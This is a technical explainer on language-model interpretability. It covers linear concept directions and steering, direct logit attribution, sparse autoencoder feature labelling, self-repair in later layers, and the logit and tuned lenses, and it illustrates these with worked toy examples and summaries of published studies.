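The general result needs one assumption, that the difference within every counterfactual pair is a positive number α (alpha) times the same direction *d*. Write *h* for the final hidden state, and *h* · *v* for multiplying *h* and *v* number by number and adding up the products. Then:

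1. The log-odds of "good" over "bad" are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The softmax total cancels in that ratio, so the log-odds equal the logit difference.
2. The logit difference is *h* · (vector of "good") minus *h* · (vector of "bad"), which is the same as *h* · (vector of "good" minus vector of "bad").
3. The difference in brackets is α*d*, which gives

log-odds of one word over the other = α × (*h* · *d*)

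All pairs for a concept share the same direction, but each pair has its own α. If the assumption holds, scores from "good" and "bad" must rank all texts in the same order as scores from "excellent" and "terrible", and the same texts must score above zero. The sizes of the scores aren't comparable across pairs. The −3.2 and the −4.0 come from the same hidden state, so the −3.2 doesn't indicate a milder opinion.

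In a real model the differences are only roughly parallel, so Park, Choe and Veitch average them over all the pairs for a concept. The differences for the two toy pairs average to (0, 1.8, 0), which gives a score of −3.6, the average of the pairs' scores of −4.0 and −3.2. The score along the averaged direction equals the average of the pairs' scores for any set of pairs, so someone who can see a model's logits but not its vectors can still compute it. Averaging also reduces the effect of anything peculiar to one pair. If the third number of "terrible" were 0.6 instead of zero, the second pair would score −3.5, and the extra −0.3 would come from whatever the third number encodes.

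*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves the converse, that if one pair's log-odds are a fixed multiple of another pair's after every possible text, the two vector differences are parallel, at least within the part of the space that affects predictions. A researcher can test whether two pairs are parallel by computing the log-odds of both for a few hundred varied texts and plotting one against the other. Parallel pairs give a straight line through zero. A line that misses zero suggests a constant preference for one of the words, like the bias that Zhao and colleagues measured with "N/A". Wide scatter means that at least one pair also measures something else.

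### Why steering needs another vector

The dot product of the hidden state and (0, 1, 0) measures sentiment. One could add the same vector to the hidden state to steer the model towards praise, but this can also change other concepts.

Suppose the toy model also has a direction for formality, (0, 0.5, 1), which comes from pairs such as "kids" and "children". The review's hidden state has a sentiment product of −2.0 and a formality product of −0.5. Adding 4 × (0, 1, 0) raises sentiment to +2.0, as intended, but also raises formality to +1.5. Adding 4 × (0, 1, −0.5) raises sentiment to +2.0 without changing formality.

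A steering vector for a concept must have a positive dot product with that concept's measuring direction and a zero dot product with the measuring direction of every concept that can vary independently of it. Park, Choe and Veitch call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently, meaning that all their combinations exist. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" are all words. English-to-French and English-to-Russian aren't separable, because no word can be the French and the Russian version at once.

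Finding the steering vector this way would require the directions of thousands of other concepts. The geometry of the word vectors is not a reliable shortcut, because the softmax probabilities don't determine it. If we double the second number in every word vector of the toy model and halve it in every hidden state, their products stay the same, and so does every probability. But the cosine similarity between the sentiment and formality directions, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles, rises from 0.45 to 0.71. Any invertible linear map of the word vectors also leaves the probabilities unchanged if the matching inverse map is applied to the hidden states. For any two concepts, two models can therefore make identical predictions but have different angles between the concepts' directions.

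This problem affects cosine similarities between concept directions, so a paper that reports them has to justify its choice of geometry. Logit differences are unaffected because each is the dot product of a hidden state and a difference of word vectors.

Park, Choe and Veitch choose the geometry by requiring that causally separable concepts lie at right angles. They call a product with this property a causal inner product. To find one, they assume that if we pick a token at random from the vocabulary, counting rare and common tokens equally, knowing whether it is French tells us almost nothing about whether it is male or female. From this they derive a formula that uses the covariance matrix *C* of the word vectors, a table of how much each number varies over the vocabulary and how much each two numbers vary together:

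causal inner product of *a* and *b* = *a* · (*C*⁻¹*b*)

steering vector = *C*⁻¹ × measuring direction

In the toy model, suppose the second number has a variance of 1.25, the third has a variance of 1, their covariance is 0.5, and the first number is uncorrelated with both. Multiplying (0, 1, 0) by the inverse of the covariance matrix gives (0, 1, −0.5), the vector that changed sentiment without changing formality. The causal inner product of the sentiment and formality directions is therefore zero, as required.

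For vectors of length *n*, the assumption leaves *n* numbers in the formula free. The researchers set them all to 1 for simplicity and had no principled reason to prefer this choice.

### The experiments with Llama 2

Park, Choe and Veitch tested the theory on the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. They collected word pairs for 27 concepts, from 4 pairs for pronouns and possessives ("he", "his") to 63 for plurals ("album", "albums"). Most of the concepts are grammatical, but four are translations between languages and one is word frequency. They dropped every word that Llama 2 splits into multiple tokens, such as "princess", which becomes "prin" and "cess". They couldn't remove the noise from tokens that also begin other words, such as the French "est", which begins "estuary".

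For each pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how far the omitted pair's difference pointed along it. They compared this with the differences within 100,000 random word pairs. The real pairs aligned much better with the direction for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, as in "bus" and "seats". Perhaps this relation isn't a single factor of variation, since the parts of different things have little in common.

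The directions for most separable concepts were also nearly at right angles to each other under the causal inner product, and the exceptions often made sense. For instance, the direction for capital letters overlapped with the one for translation into German, which capitalises all nouns. The ordinary dot product also worked surprisingly well in Llama 2, but it failed in Google's Gemma-2B, where the causal inner product still worked.

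The researchers next tested whether a direction computed from word pairs could distinguish passages of running text. They computed the French-to-Spanish direction from 35 pairs such as "année" and "año", then took its dot product with the final hidden state of each of 218 French and 214 Spanish Wikipedia passages. Each passage was cut off before a word such as "musique" or "música". French passages tended to score below zero and Spanish ones above, as the theory predicts. The male-to-female direction didn't separate the two languages.

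This experiment comes closest to measuring the sentiment of a review, but language is an easier case. A French passage nearly always continues in French, while an apology may follow a hostile review.

A test of steering used 15 sentence openings generated with ChatGPT, selected because Llama 2's most likely next word was "king". Adding growing multiples of the male-to-female steering vector to the final hidden state raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but barely changed those of "King" over "king". After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely word and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word became "woman", with "queen" second.

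The 27 concepts don't include sentiment or moral stance. The closest thing to a sentiment pair is "bad" and "terrible", which the researchers used as an example of a common and a rare word, but which could also be used for the strength of a criticism. The theory supports a sentiment or moral direction only if someone first shows that the relevant pairs are parallel, for instance with the leave-one-out comparison above. It also covers only single tokens and the final hidden state, while most of the evidence for a sentiment direction comes from hidden states in earlier layers.

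*The Information Geometry of Softmax*, by the three original authors and Todd Nief, later revised the account of steering. They object that logit differences aren't probabilities, so the log-odds of "King" over "king" can stay constant while both words lose probability to a third. They show this in Gemma-3-4B with a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and", where they tried to change plain verbs such as "maintain" into "maintains". When they added a measuring vector to the hidden state, much of the probability went to the unrelated word "to" partway through the change.

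Their remedy, dual steering, moves the hidden state in small steps and multiplies the measuring vector by an inverse covariance matrix at each step. The matrix weights every word by its current probability instead of counting all words equally. They prove that this reaches a chosen value of the measured concept with the smallest possible change in the output probabilities. They measure that change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In their tests, dual steering preserved unrelated probabilities better than direct addition. The method relies on a probe that measures the concept without entanglement, which they call a stringent requirement.

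### Doubts about the causal inner product

Right angles between unrelated concepts are weaker evidence than they appear. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word refers to an animal. They found that in Gemma-2B the direction for "animal" is at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal".

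*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that running the same code on other words put joy at right angles to sadness, although the two are opposites. Categories filled with random objects produced the same pattern, and so did word vectors from an untrained model. This is partly because two random directions in a space with *n* dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of 1/√*n*, or about 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Multiplying by the inverse covariance pushes the word vectors further towards right angles.

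This criticism doesn't affect the measurement theorem, which makes no use of angles between concepts. The theorem needs parallel differences within a concept, and random vectors don't produce those. The criticism does matter for comparing emotions by their angles, because a geometry that places joy at right angles to sadness doesn't show the contrast between them.

*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether the geometry helps to carry a concept direction from one language to another, using the same 27 concepts and 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Rescaling with the inverse covariance beat a plain alignment method in 50.3% of comparisons. When the matrix was replaced with a fake one that had the same variances in random directions, it won 51.0% of the time. The specific directions in the covariance matrix therefore gave no measurable benefit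 for this task.

They also found that differences between word vectors lie mostly in directions where the vocabulary varies a lot, while differences between hidden states lie mostly where it varies little. We would expect this from the steering formula, since an inverse covariance shrinks the high-variance parts of a vector and enlarges the rest. But the weights of trained probes, which are measuring vectors, also lay in the low-variance directions, so the formula can't be the whole explanation. A low cosine similarity between a word-pair direction and a hidden-state direction therefore doesn't show that they concern different concepts.

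### Why training might produce shared directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers two explanations for why a model's word pairs are parallel even though it isn't explicitly trained to make them so. Both are based on a simplified language in which a list of yes-or-no concepts determines each word. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open, so either "king" or "queen" can follow.

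The first explanation supposes that in every context that leaves gender open, the model gives the same odds for the male word over the female word, for every gender pair. The log of these odds is the dot product of the hidden state and the pair's difference vector. All the gender pairs' difference vectors then have the same dot product with each of these hidden states, so they must be identical within the space that the hidden states span. Jiang and colleagues call this equal-odds condition log-odds matching. It holds when concepts are statistically independent, but in real text they often aren't. For example, a sentence about nursing may leave gender open and still shift the odds.

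The second explanation doesn't need that condition and applies to contexts that settle the concept. After a context that settles gender as female, "king" should have a probability of zero. Softmax can't produce an exact zero, so training keeps increasing the product of the hidden state and the difference vector. Many difference vectors could achieve this, but gradient descent, which adjusts a model's numbers in small steps to reduce its loss, converges with this kind of loss on the direction that separates the "female" contexts from the "male" ones by the widest margin. Every gender pair has to separate the same contexts, so their difference vectors all end up pointing in the same direction.

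Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between any two such differences approaches 1 if the hidden states stay fixed during training. If training adjusts the hidden states too, and all the vectors start with equal lengths and at right angles to each other, the word differences also become parallel to the differences between hidden states. The measuring and steering vectors would then coincide, which may be why the ordinary dot product works fairly well in Llama 2.

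The proofs about gradient descent cover only a simplified version of training, with one concept, two contexts and vectors that can move independently. The researchers therefore also simulated the full prediction task with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, and the average similarity within a concept was at least 0.97. Agreement was much weaker in Llama 2, where they compared French and Spanish versions of the same sentences. The resulting direction matched related word-pair directions better than unrelated ones, but the similarities were at most about 0.35.

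Under this account, word pairs for sentiment should be parallel to the extent that the same contexts rule out "good" and "excellent". A review that calls a meal decent but unremarkable rules out "excellent" but not "good", so we should expect these pairs to be less parallel than those for gender.

### Which directions follow from the predictions

Marconato and colleagues prove that if two models give identical probabilities after every text, the parts of their vectors that affect predictions differ only by an invertible linear map, even if one model uses longer vectors than the other. Linear maps keep parallel vectors parallel, so within those parts a direction from word pairs exists in both models or in neither. The direction therefore does not depend on which of the two sets of weights training produced. The remaining parts of the vectors can differ in any way.

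They prove a similar result about prompts. A researcher might add the question "Is the text written in English?" to a passage and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In some models, the part of the hidden state that determines these probabilities might be a linear function of the hidden state before the question. A linear probe on the passage alone could then reproduce the probabilities exactly. Under certain conditions, either all models with the same predictions have this property for a given question or none do. If a model has it for the prompt "This movie is", a researcher can measure sentiment at the end of the review and get the same reading as after the prompt.

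The theorem doesn't specify which prompts have this property in real models. It also requires exactly equal probabilities and a shared vocabulary, and no two separately trained models meet the first condition. Marconato and colleagues add that parallel differences appear in plots of whole vectors, though their theory doesn't guarantee this. Something else about the architecture or training must be keeping the irrelevant parts small.

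### Concepts without clean word pairs

Many concepts have no suitable pair of tokens. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give truthfulness as an example. "The earth is flat" is false, but no single word in it is untruthful. They add that even a suitable pair can be ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in first letter and in rank in a deck of cards. Averaging over many pairs helps only if the other pairs don't share the ambiguity.

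Their method starts from pairs of prompts instead of pairs of words. For each pair, they subtract the hidden state of the negative prompt from that of the positive one, scale the difference to a length of one, and add up the results. The direction of this sum is the maximum-likelihood estimate if the differences scatter evenly around one true direction. Scaling keeps any pair with a very large difference from dominating the sum.

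One experiment used six questions, each with a true and a false answer, to obtain a direction for truthfulness. This direction was then used to choose between answers on TruthfulQA, a test with tempting false answers. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 59.7% with this method, compared with 31.0% on the standard version of the test. An older method, which takes the direction in which the hidden states vary most, reached 58.2%, so most of the gain comes from using hidden states at all. With or without the covariance matrix, the new direction was also nearly the same as a plain average of the differences.

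Nguyen and Leng also computed a direction for utility from pairs of scenarios in which one outcome is better than the other. Of the concepts in these papers, utility is the closest to moral stance, although a pleasant outcome and a right action are different things. Scenario pairs are more flexible than word pairs, but they are more likely to capture unintended differences. Two prompts can differ in length, topic and tone as well as in the intended concept, and the direction will include any difference that recurs across the pairs.

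The only obstacle to using some moral terms, such as "impermissible", is that they span several tokens. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) extends the framework to such words, which would make them usable.

### Evidence against purely linear representation

A probe can succeed without a shared direction, although people often cite the success of probes as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), a study of image models, distinguishes linear separability from having a consistent direction. A concept is linearly separable if a flat boundary divides the examples with one value from those with the other. It has a consistent direction only if changing the value moves every example the same way. For example, a boundary might separate favourable from unfavourable reviews even though the step from one to the other differs between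 films and restaurants. The probe would be accurate, but no single vector would turn every unfavourable review into a favourable one.

Some concepts also need more than one dimension. Marconato and colleagues mention models that arrange certain tokens in a circle, which would suit anything that repeats, such as the days of the week. Acharya and colleagues cite the same line of research and call the one-dimensional hypothesis an approximation.

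In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues show that the midpoint between two hidden states doesn't represent an even mixture of the two predictions. Halfway between a context that calls for "Paris" and one that calls for "Berlin", both names lose probability and words that fit either context, such as "the", gain it. The same distinction affects average sentiment scores. If one review has a logit difference of −4 and another has +1, the average logit difference is −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% share for "good" within the pair, but the average of the two shares is 37%. Both are legitimate summaries, so a report should specify which one it uses.

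A single direction may not capture moral stance. An act can be forbidden, optional or required, and the step from "forbidden" to "optional" need not be parallel to the step from "optional" to "required". If it isn't, a score based on "wrong" and "acceptable" can't distinguish an act that the text presents as allowed but not required from one that it presents as a duty. Plotting the logit differences for the two steps against each other across many scenarios would show whether one direction is enough.

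## Splitting a word score among the model's parts

The toy model gave the negative restaurant review a sentiment score of −4.0. Because the final hidden state is the sum of the outputs of the model's parts, this score splits into one contribution per part. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. It can show, for instance, whether a score comes from the word "cold" in the review or from a general tendency to predict "bad" after "was".

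### Adding up the contributions

Suppose the toy model has one attention head and one feed-forward block. At the last token, "was", each adds a vector to the token's own vector. A part's contribution is the dot product of the vector it adds with (0, 2.0, 0), the vector of "good" minus the vector of "bad".

| Part | What it wrote | Effect on "good" | Effect on "bad" | Contribution to the difference |
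|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token's own vector | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Attention head | (0.5, −1.5, 0) | −1.4 | +1.6 | −3.0 |
| Feed-forward block | (0, −0.5, 0) | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Sum | (1.0, −2.0, 0.5) | −1.8 | +2.2 | −4.0 |

The head supplies three quarters of the score. For "excellent" and "terrible", the contributions are 0, −2.4 and −0.8, so the head's share is the same. Parallel pairs always give the same shares. If two pairs of answer words give clearly different shares, they probably don't measure the same property.

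A head's output is itself a weighted sum over earlier positions, so *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, divides each head's contribution among the tokens that the head read from. If "cold" accounted for −1.2 of the −1.5 that the toy head wrote, it would account for −2.4 of the sentiment score. A feed-forward block's contribution can be divided in the same way among the entries of its longer list, which researchers call neurons.

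In real models, many parts contribute to a word score. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applied the method to prompts with labelled examples. In a Qwen model, 14 heads carried half of the direct effect on the choice between two labels, and 46 carried 80%. The last feed-forward blocks favoured the label that appeared most often in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues had found this bias in GPT-3's answers, and attribution can trace such a bias to particular parts of a model.

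### What normalisation changes

The toy example has left out normalisation so far. With it, and with its learned weights folded into the word vectors, the formula becomes

logit difference = sum of the contributions ÷ size of the final hidden state

where the size is the root mean square of the entries. In the toy model the size is 1.32, so the score shrinks from −4.0 to −3.02 and the head's contribution from −3.0 to −2.27. The shares stay the same because every part is divided by the same number.

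The −2.27 attributed to the head does not predict how much the score would change if the head were removed. Removing the head's output leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which has a size of 0.5. The remaining difference of −1.0 is now divided by 0.5, which gives a score of −2.0. The score has moved by 1.02, less than half of 2.27, because dividing by the smaller size magnifies the feed-forward block's contribution.

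Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for the attention heads of the smallest GPT-2. They subtracted each head's output from the final hidden state, normalised again, and compared the resulting change in the correct next token's logit with the head's attribution. The average error was 49% of the average true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). When they retrained the model with a fixed scale in place of normalisation, the error was zero.

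The 49% applies to single logits and may not hold for logit differences. For a difference, the error equals the difference that remains after the removal, multiplied by the change in (1 ÷ size), so it is small when the model's other parts together favor "good" and "bad" about equally. Errors in the sizes of the contributions can also leave their pattern intact. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) repeated its attributions by measuring direct effects and got results that differed only in magnitude.

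Attribution is much more accurate as an account of the score that the model actually produced. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the contributions summed to within 0.04 of a logit difference of 4.31. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the attention weights and part of the feed-forward computation as well as the normalisation. This turns the whole model into a sum of contributions from the input tokens, and the sum matched the output almost exactly in models with up to 70 billion parameters. But the frozen values are valid for only one input, so changing a word of the review means computing everything again.

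Some neurons affect the score only by changing the hidden state's size. If a toy neuron added 3 to the third number of the hidden state, its direct contribution to the sentiment score would be zero, but the size would rise to 2.40 and the score would weaken from −3.02 to −1.67. GPT-2 has such "confidence neurons" in its last feed-forward block. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the outputs of three of them with their averages, the medium-sized model's predictions got worse, but those of the version without normalisation didn't change. A weaker sentiment score can therefore mean the model has become less sure of its next word in general.

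### Words that the weights promote

A feed-forward neuron always adds the same vector, but in different amounts. In vocabulary projection, a researcher scores this vector against every token in the vocabulary, without running the model on any text, and lists the tokens it raises most. The toy block's vector, (0, −0.5, 0), raises the logit of "bad" by 0.5 and lowers that of "good" by 0.5, which multiplies the odds of "bad" over "good" by about 2.7.

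In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 and a model trained on Wikipedia. They drew ten vectors at random from each layer and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns among each vector's top 30 tokens. A pattern had to cover at least four tokens. One GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". Another promoted units and quantities such as "kg", "percent" and "yards".

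In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens for single neurons' vectors fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. The results for random vectors are a warning that people find themes in random word lists too. The output of a whole feed-forward block was harder to interpret than the vectors of single neurons. In GPT-2, only 12% of its top tokens fitted a pattern, not counting patterns of punctuation and very common words.

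The researchers then used the word lists to change what GPT-2 wrote. They picked ten vectors that promoted words like "safe" and "thank" and kept them active while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce abusive text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model's general predictions became somewhat worse. With ten vectors chosen by an automatic toxicity grader, the share fell only to 52.7%.

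The neurons in many current models multiply two quantities, so their activity can be negative. When it is, a neuron whose top word is "excellent" lowers the score of "excellent". A list of a neuron's top words can therefore suggest the opposite of its actual effect if the list omits the sign of the activity.

An attention head has no fixed vector of this kind because its output depends on the tokens it attends to, so researchers have to collect its contributions over many inputs. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives an example from a model of Sudoku-like puzzles, in which some heads each cover a few rows or columns. When a digit is already in a column, the head covering that column lowers the digit's logit for every cell in it and raises the logits of the digits still missing. Few heads in ordinary language models have such a clearly defined function.

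### Labelling features by the words they raise

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual explanation, called superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts share neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that is trained to undo this sharing. It rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a long learned list, often with 16,000 or more entries. Each vector is a feature, and its weight for a given hidden state is the feature's activation.

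The features come without names. The usual way to label one is to collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what they have in common. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to label a feature by its effect on the output instead. The first is vocabulary projection, which takes one matrix multiplication per feature. The second is to turn the feature up while the model reads some random texts and record which tokens' logits change most.

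A feature's input and output labels can differ. One feature was active on sentences about business competition but raised the scores of words about war. Together, the labels suggest that it promotes "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither label would show alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well each label described the texts that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, they turned up the feature while the model wrote short texts, did the same with two random features, and asked a language model which of the three sets of texts fitted the label. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time. For hidden-state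 features in Google's Gemma 2, labels from activating texts passed the output test 49.2% of the time and labels from vocabulary projection passed 56.5% of the time. Labels from activating texts usually did better on the input test, and labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall.

A gap of seven points is modest, and the researchers acknowledge that the output test is noisy. Their comparison by hand is more informative. For 100 features whose labels had passed both tests, they compared the label from activating texts with the one from vocabulary projection. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features and related for 46%, and they had no clear connection for the other 13%. Where they were related, one was broader than the other or each described a different side of the feature.

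Word lists can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Researchers call a feature dead if it never activates on the texts they collect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the words whose scores such features raise or lower, and these prompts activated 62% of the dead hidden-state features in their sample. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and one word. This method doesn't work for features with no natural words, such as one that tracks position in a sentence.

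### Responding to a concept or producing it

For someone measuring sentiment, the question is whether a feature responds to a complaint in the text or makes the model write one. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, call the first kind input features and the second output features. They give each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens at the top of its vocabulary projection:

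- **Input score.** They collect the texts that activate the feature, take the token in each text that activates it most, and compute the share of these tokens that are among the 20.
- **Output score.** They turn the feature up strongly after the neutral opening "In my experience," and measure how far the best-placed of the 20 tokens rises in rank and probability.

They scored 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

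One feature in layer 8 has variants of "primary" as its top tokens, an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers turned it up, the model wrote "school" over and over instead of "primary", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has variants of "hair" as its top tokens, an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. When the researchers turned it up to a moderate strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

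A feature's top words may not reflect the sentiment of the text. An early feature with "terrible" at the top of its list may only detect that word, so it would also be active in "not terrible". A late feature with "sorry" at the top may be active because the text is hostile and an apology is coming next. Input features are better for measuring the sentiment of the text, and output features are better for measuring the sentiment of the continuation.

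The choice of features matters for steering. Arad and colleagues counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in steered continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 over all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 over features with output scores of at least 0.9. Even within the later layers, keeping only high-scoring features raised the average from about 0.8 to the same range. This test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

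AxBench, a steering benchmark in which a language model grades the texts, is a more independent test. In the larger model, filtering features by output score raised the average grade from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The paper's headline claim of a two- to threefold improvement is relative to lower grades that AxBench's creators had published, not to its own unfiltered runs. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. The filter drops concepts whose features score badly, so it identifies features that work but doesn't make every concept steerable.

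*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reached a compatible result across several tasks and steering methods: the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour aren't the best ones for producing it. A feature that closely tracks moral disapproval in a text may therefore have little effect on the model's verdict.

### Effects that pass through later parts

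Direct attribution credits whichever part wrote the answer into the final hidden state, even if an earlier part supplied the information. In the toy model, the token's own vector has a direct effect of zero on the sentiment score. But if the feed-forward block is active only because it detects the 0.5 that the vector put in the third number, removing the 0.5 would also remove the block's −1.0. The vector would then have an indirect effect of −1.0.

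Indirect effects are probably common for sentiment. A head in an early layer might gather the tone of the whole review and write it in a form that only later heads can use, and attribution would give it a score near zero. Such a score is therefore weak evidence that an early part doesn't matter. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes a bias in the direct scores of early heads and corrects it with a trained lens.

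To include indirect effects, researchers replace a part's output and run the rest of the model again. The change in the score is the part's total effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect on the most likely answer was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output should also disrupt later layers that rely on it. The two effects were only weakly correlated, except in late layers.

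### Later parts that compensate

The effects were small because later layers made up for part of the loss. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues removed the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely answer, also compensated by lowering it less once the layer that had raised it was removed.

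*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same thing with single heads on ordinary text. The paper defines self-repair as the difference between a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit and the amount the logit falls when the head's output is replaced. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in models from several families. The repair was rarely complete and varied a lot from token to token, and sometimes the prediction improved without the head.

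Part of the repair comes from normalisation alone. In the toy model, the score moved by 1.02 instead of 2.27 even though no other part had reacted. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They advise against replacing an output with zeros because this distorts the size of the hidden state most.

A few neurons account for much of the rest. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of "bad" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. The responsible neurons differ from prompt to prompt, so nobody can simply switch them off before the measurement.

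Backup heads are the remaining mechanism, and they respond more as the damage grows. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads one by one from a 410-million-parameter model, all of which retrieve information from the context. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so. Blocking only the direct connection from the removed heads to the backup heads didn't produce the same response, so the signal must reach the backup heads partly by other routes.

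A model's parts may normally contribute to a word's score in opposite directions. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites a study of 18 models in which the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as those in its favour. A sentiment score of −4.0 could likewise be the sum of much larger positive and negative contributions, and listing only the parts that favour "bad" would then misrepresent how the model produced the score.

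Compensation is less of a problem for finding the important parts than for measuring their exact effects. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts usually matter far more than the others, so those few still stand out when later parts hide some of their effect. The list is less certain near the cut-off, where a head may drop off because later parts compensate for it, while a weaker head without a backup stays on.

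## Reading intermediate layers as words

A score at the output doesn't show how early the model arrived at it. Two reviews can both end at −4.0 even though "bad" overtook "good" halfway through the layers for one and in the last layer for the other. To find out when this happened, a researcher has to use a lens, which turns the hidden states of intermediate layers into word scores. The three main lenses all apply the model's own unembedding matrix as the last step, but each prepares the hidden state differently.

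### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the simplest lens in 2020, in a post called *interpreting GPT*. The logit lens passes an intermediate hidden state *h* straight to the model's last step:

logit lens scores = unembedding matrix × norm(*h*)

Here norm is the model's final normalisation. The scores show what the model would predict if it stopped at this layer.

In GPT-2, the guesses usually became sensible somewhere in the middle of the network, and later layers refined them. After "model with 175", for example, the top guess at some intermediate layers was "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma. The lens shows only some of what is going on, as nostalgebraist warned. When a phrase containing "plasma" was repeated, GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became the lens's top guess only in the very last layers. Before then, the model must have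 kept some record of the word in a form that the lens didn't decode.

The method works because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, and because training discourages large weights, so most layers change the state only a little. But layers don't have to use the same coordinates. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors between layers and still make the same predictions, and the lens would then produce nonsense.

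A variant of the toy model shows how reading intermediate layers as words can go wrong. Suppose the hidden state in a middle layer is (−2.0, 0.3, 0.5), and the later layers swap the first two numbers by adding (2.3, −2.3, 0), which gives a final state of (0.3, −2.0, 0.5). The vector of "good" minus the vector of "bad" is still (0, 2.0, 0).

| Reading | State that meets the unembedding matrix | "good" minus "bad" |
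|---|---|---|
| Logit lens at the middle layer | (−2.0, 0.3, 0.5) | +0.6 |
| Model's output | (0.3, −2.0, 0.5) | −4.0 |

(With normalisation, the scores would be +0.5 and −3.3.) The negative sentiment was already in the first number, but the logit lens score came from the second. Someone who trusted that score would wrongly report that the later layers reversed a mild approval.

Models differ in how severe this problem is. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, before layer 21. In two other models, BLOOM and the smallest OPT, the lens's top word was often the last word the model had read, in more than half of the layers. This would be a serious error in a sentiment measurement, because the lens could return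 "terrible" after "not terrible" without the model having interpreted anything.

Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens favours some words regardless of the text. They averaged each word's lens probability over a large body of text and compared it with the word's average probability at the output. In most layers of GPT-Neo, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence. By comparison, the average output distributions of two models from another family, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits. If "good" is among the favoured words, the zero point of the sentiment score shifts by a different amount in each layer. Comparing a minimal pair at one layer removes most of this error, just as it removes the bias of a prompt.

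### The tuned lens

To correct for changing coordinates, Belrose and colleagues trained a translation for each layer:

tuned lens scores = unembedding matrix × norm(*A* × *h* + *b*)

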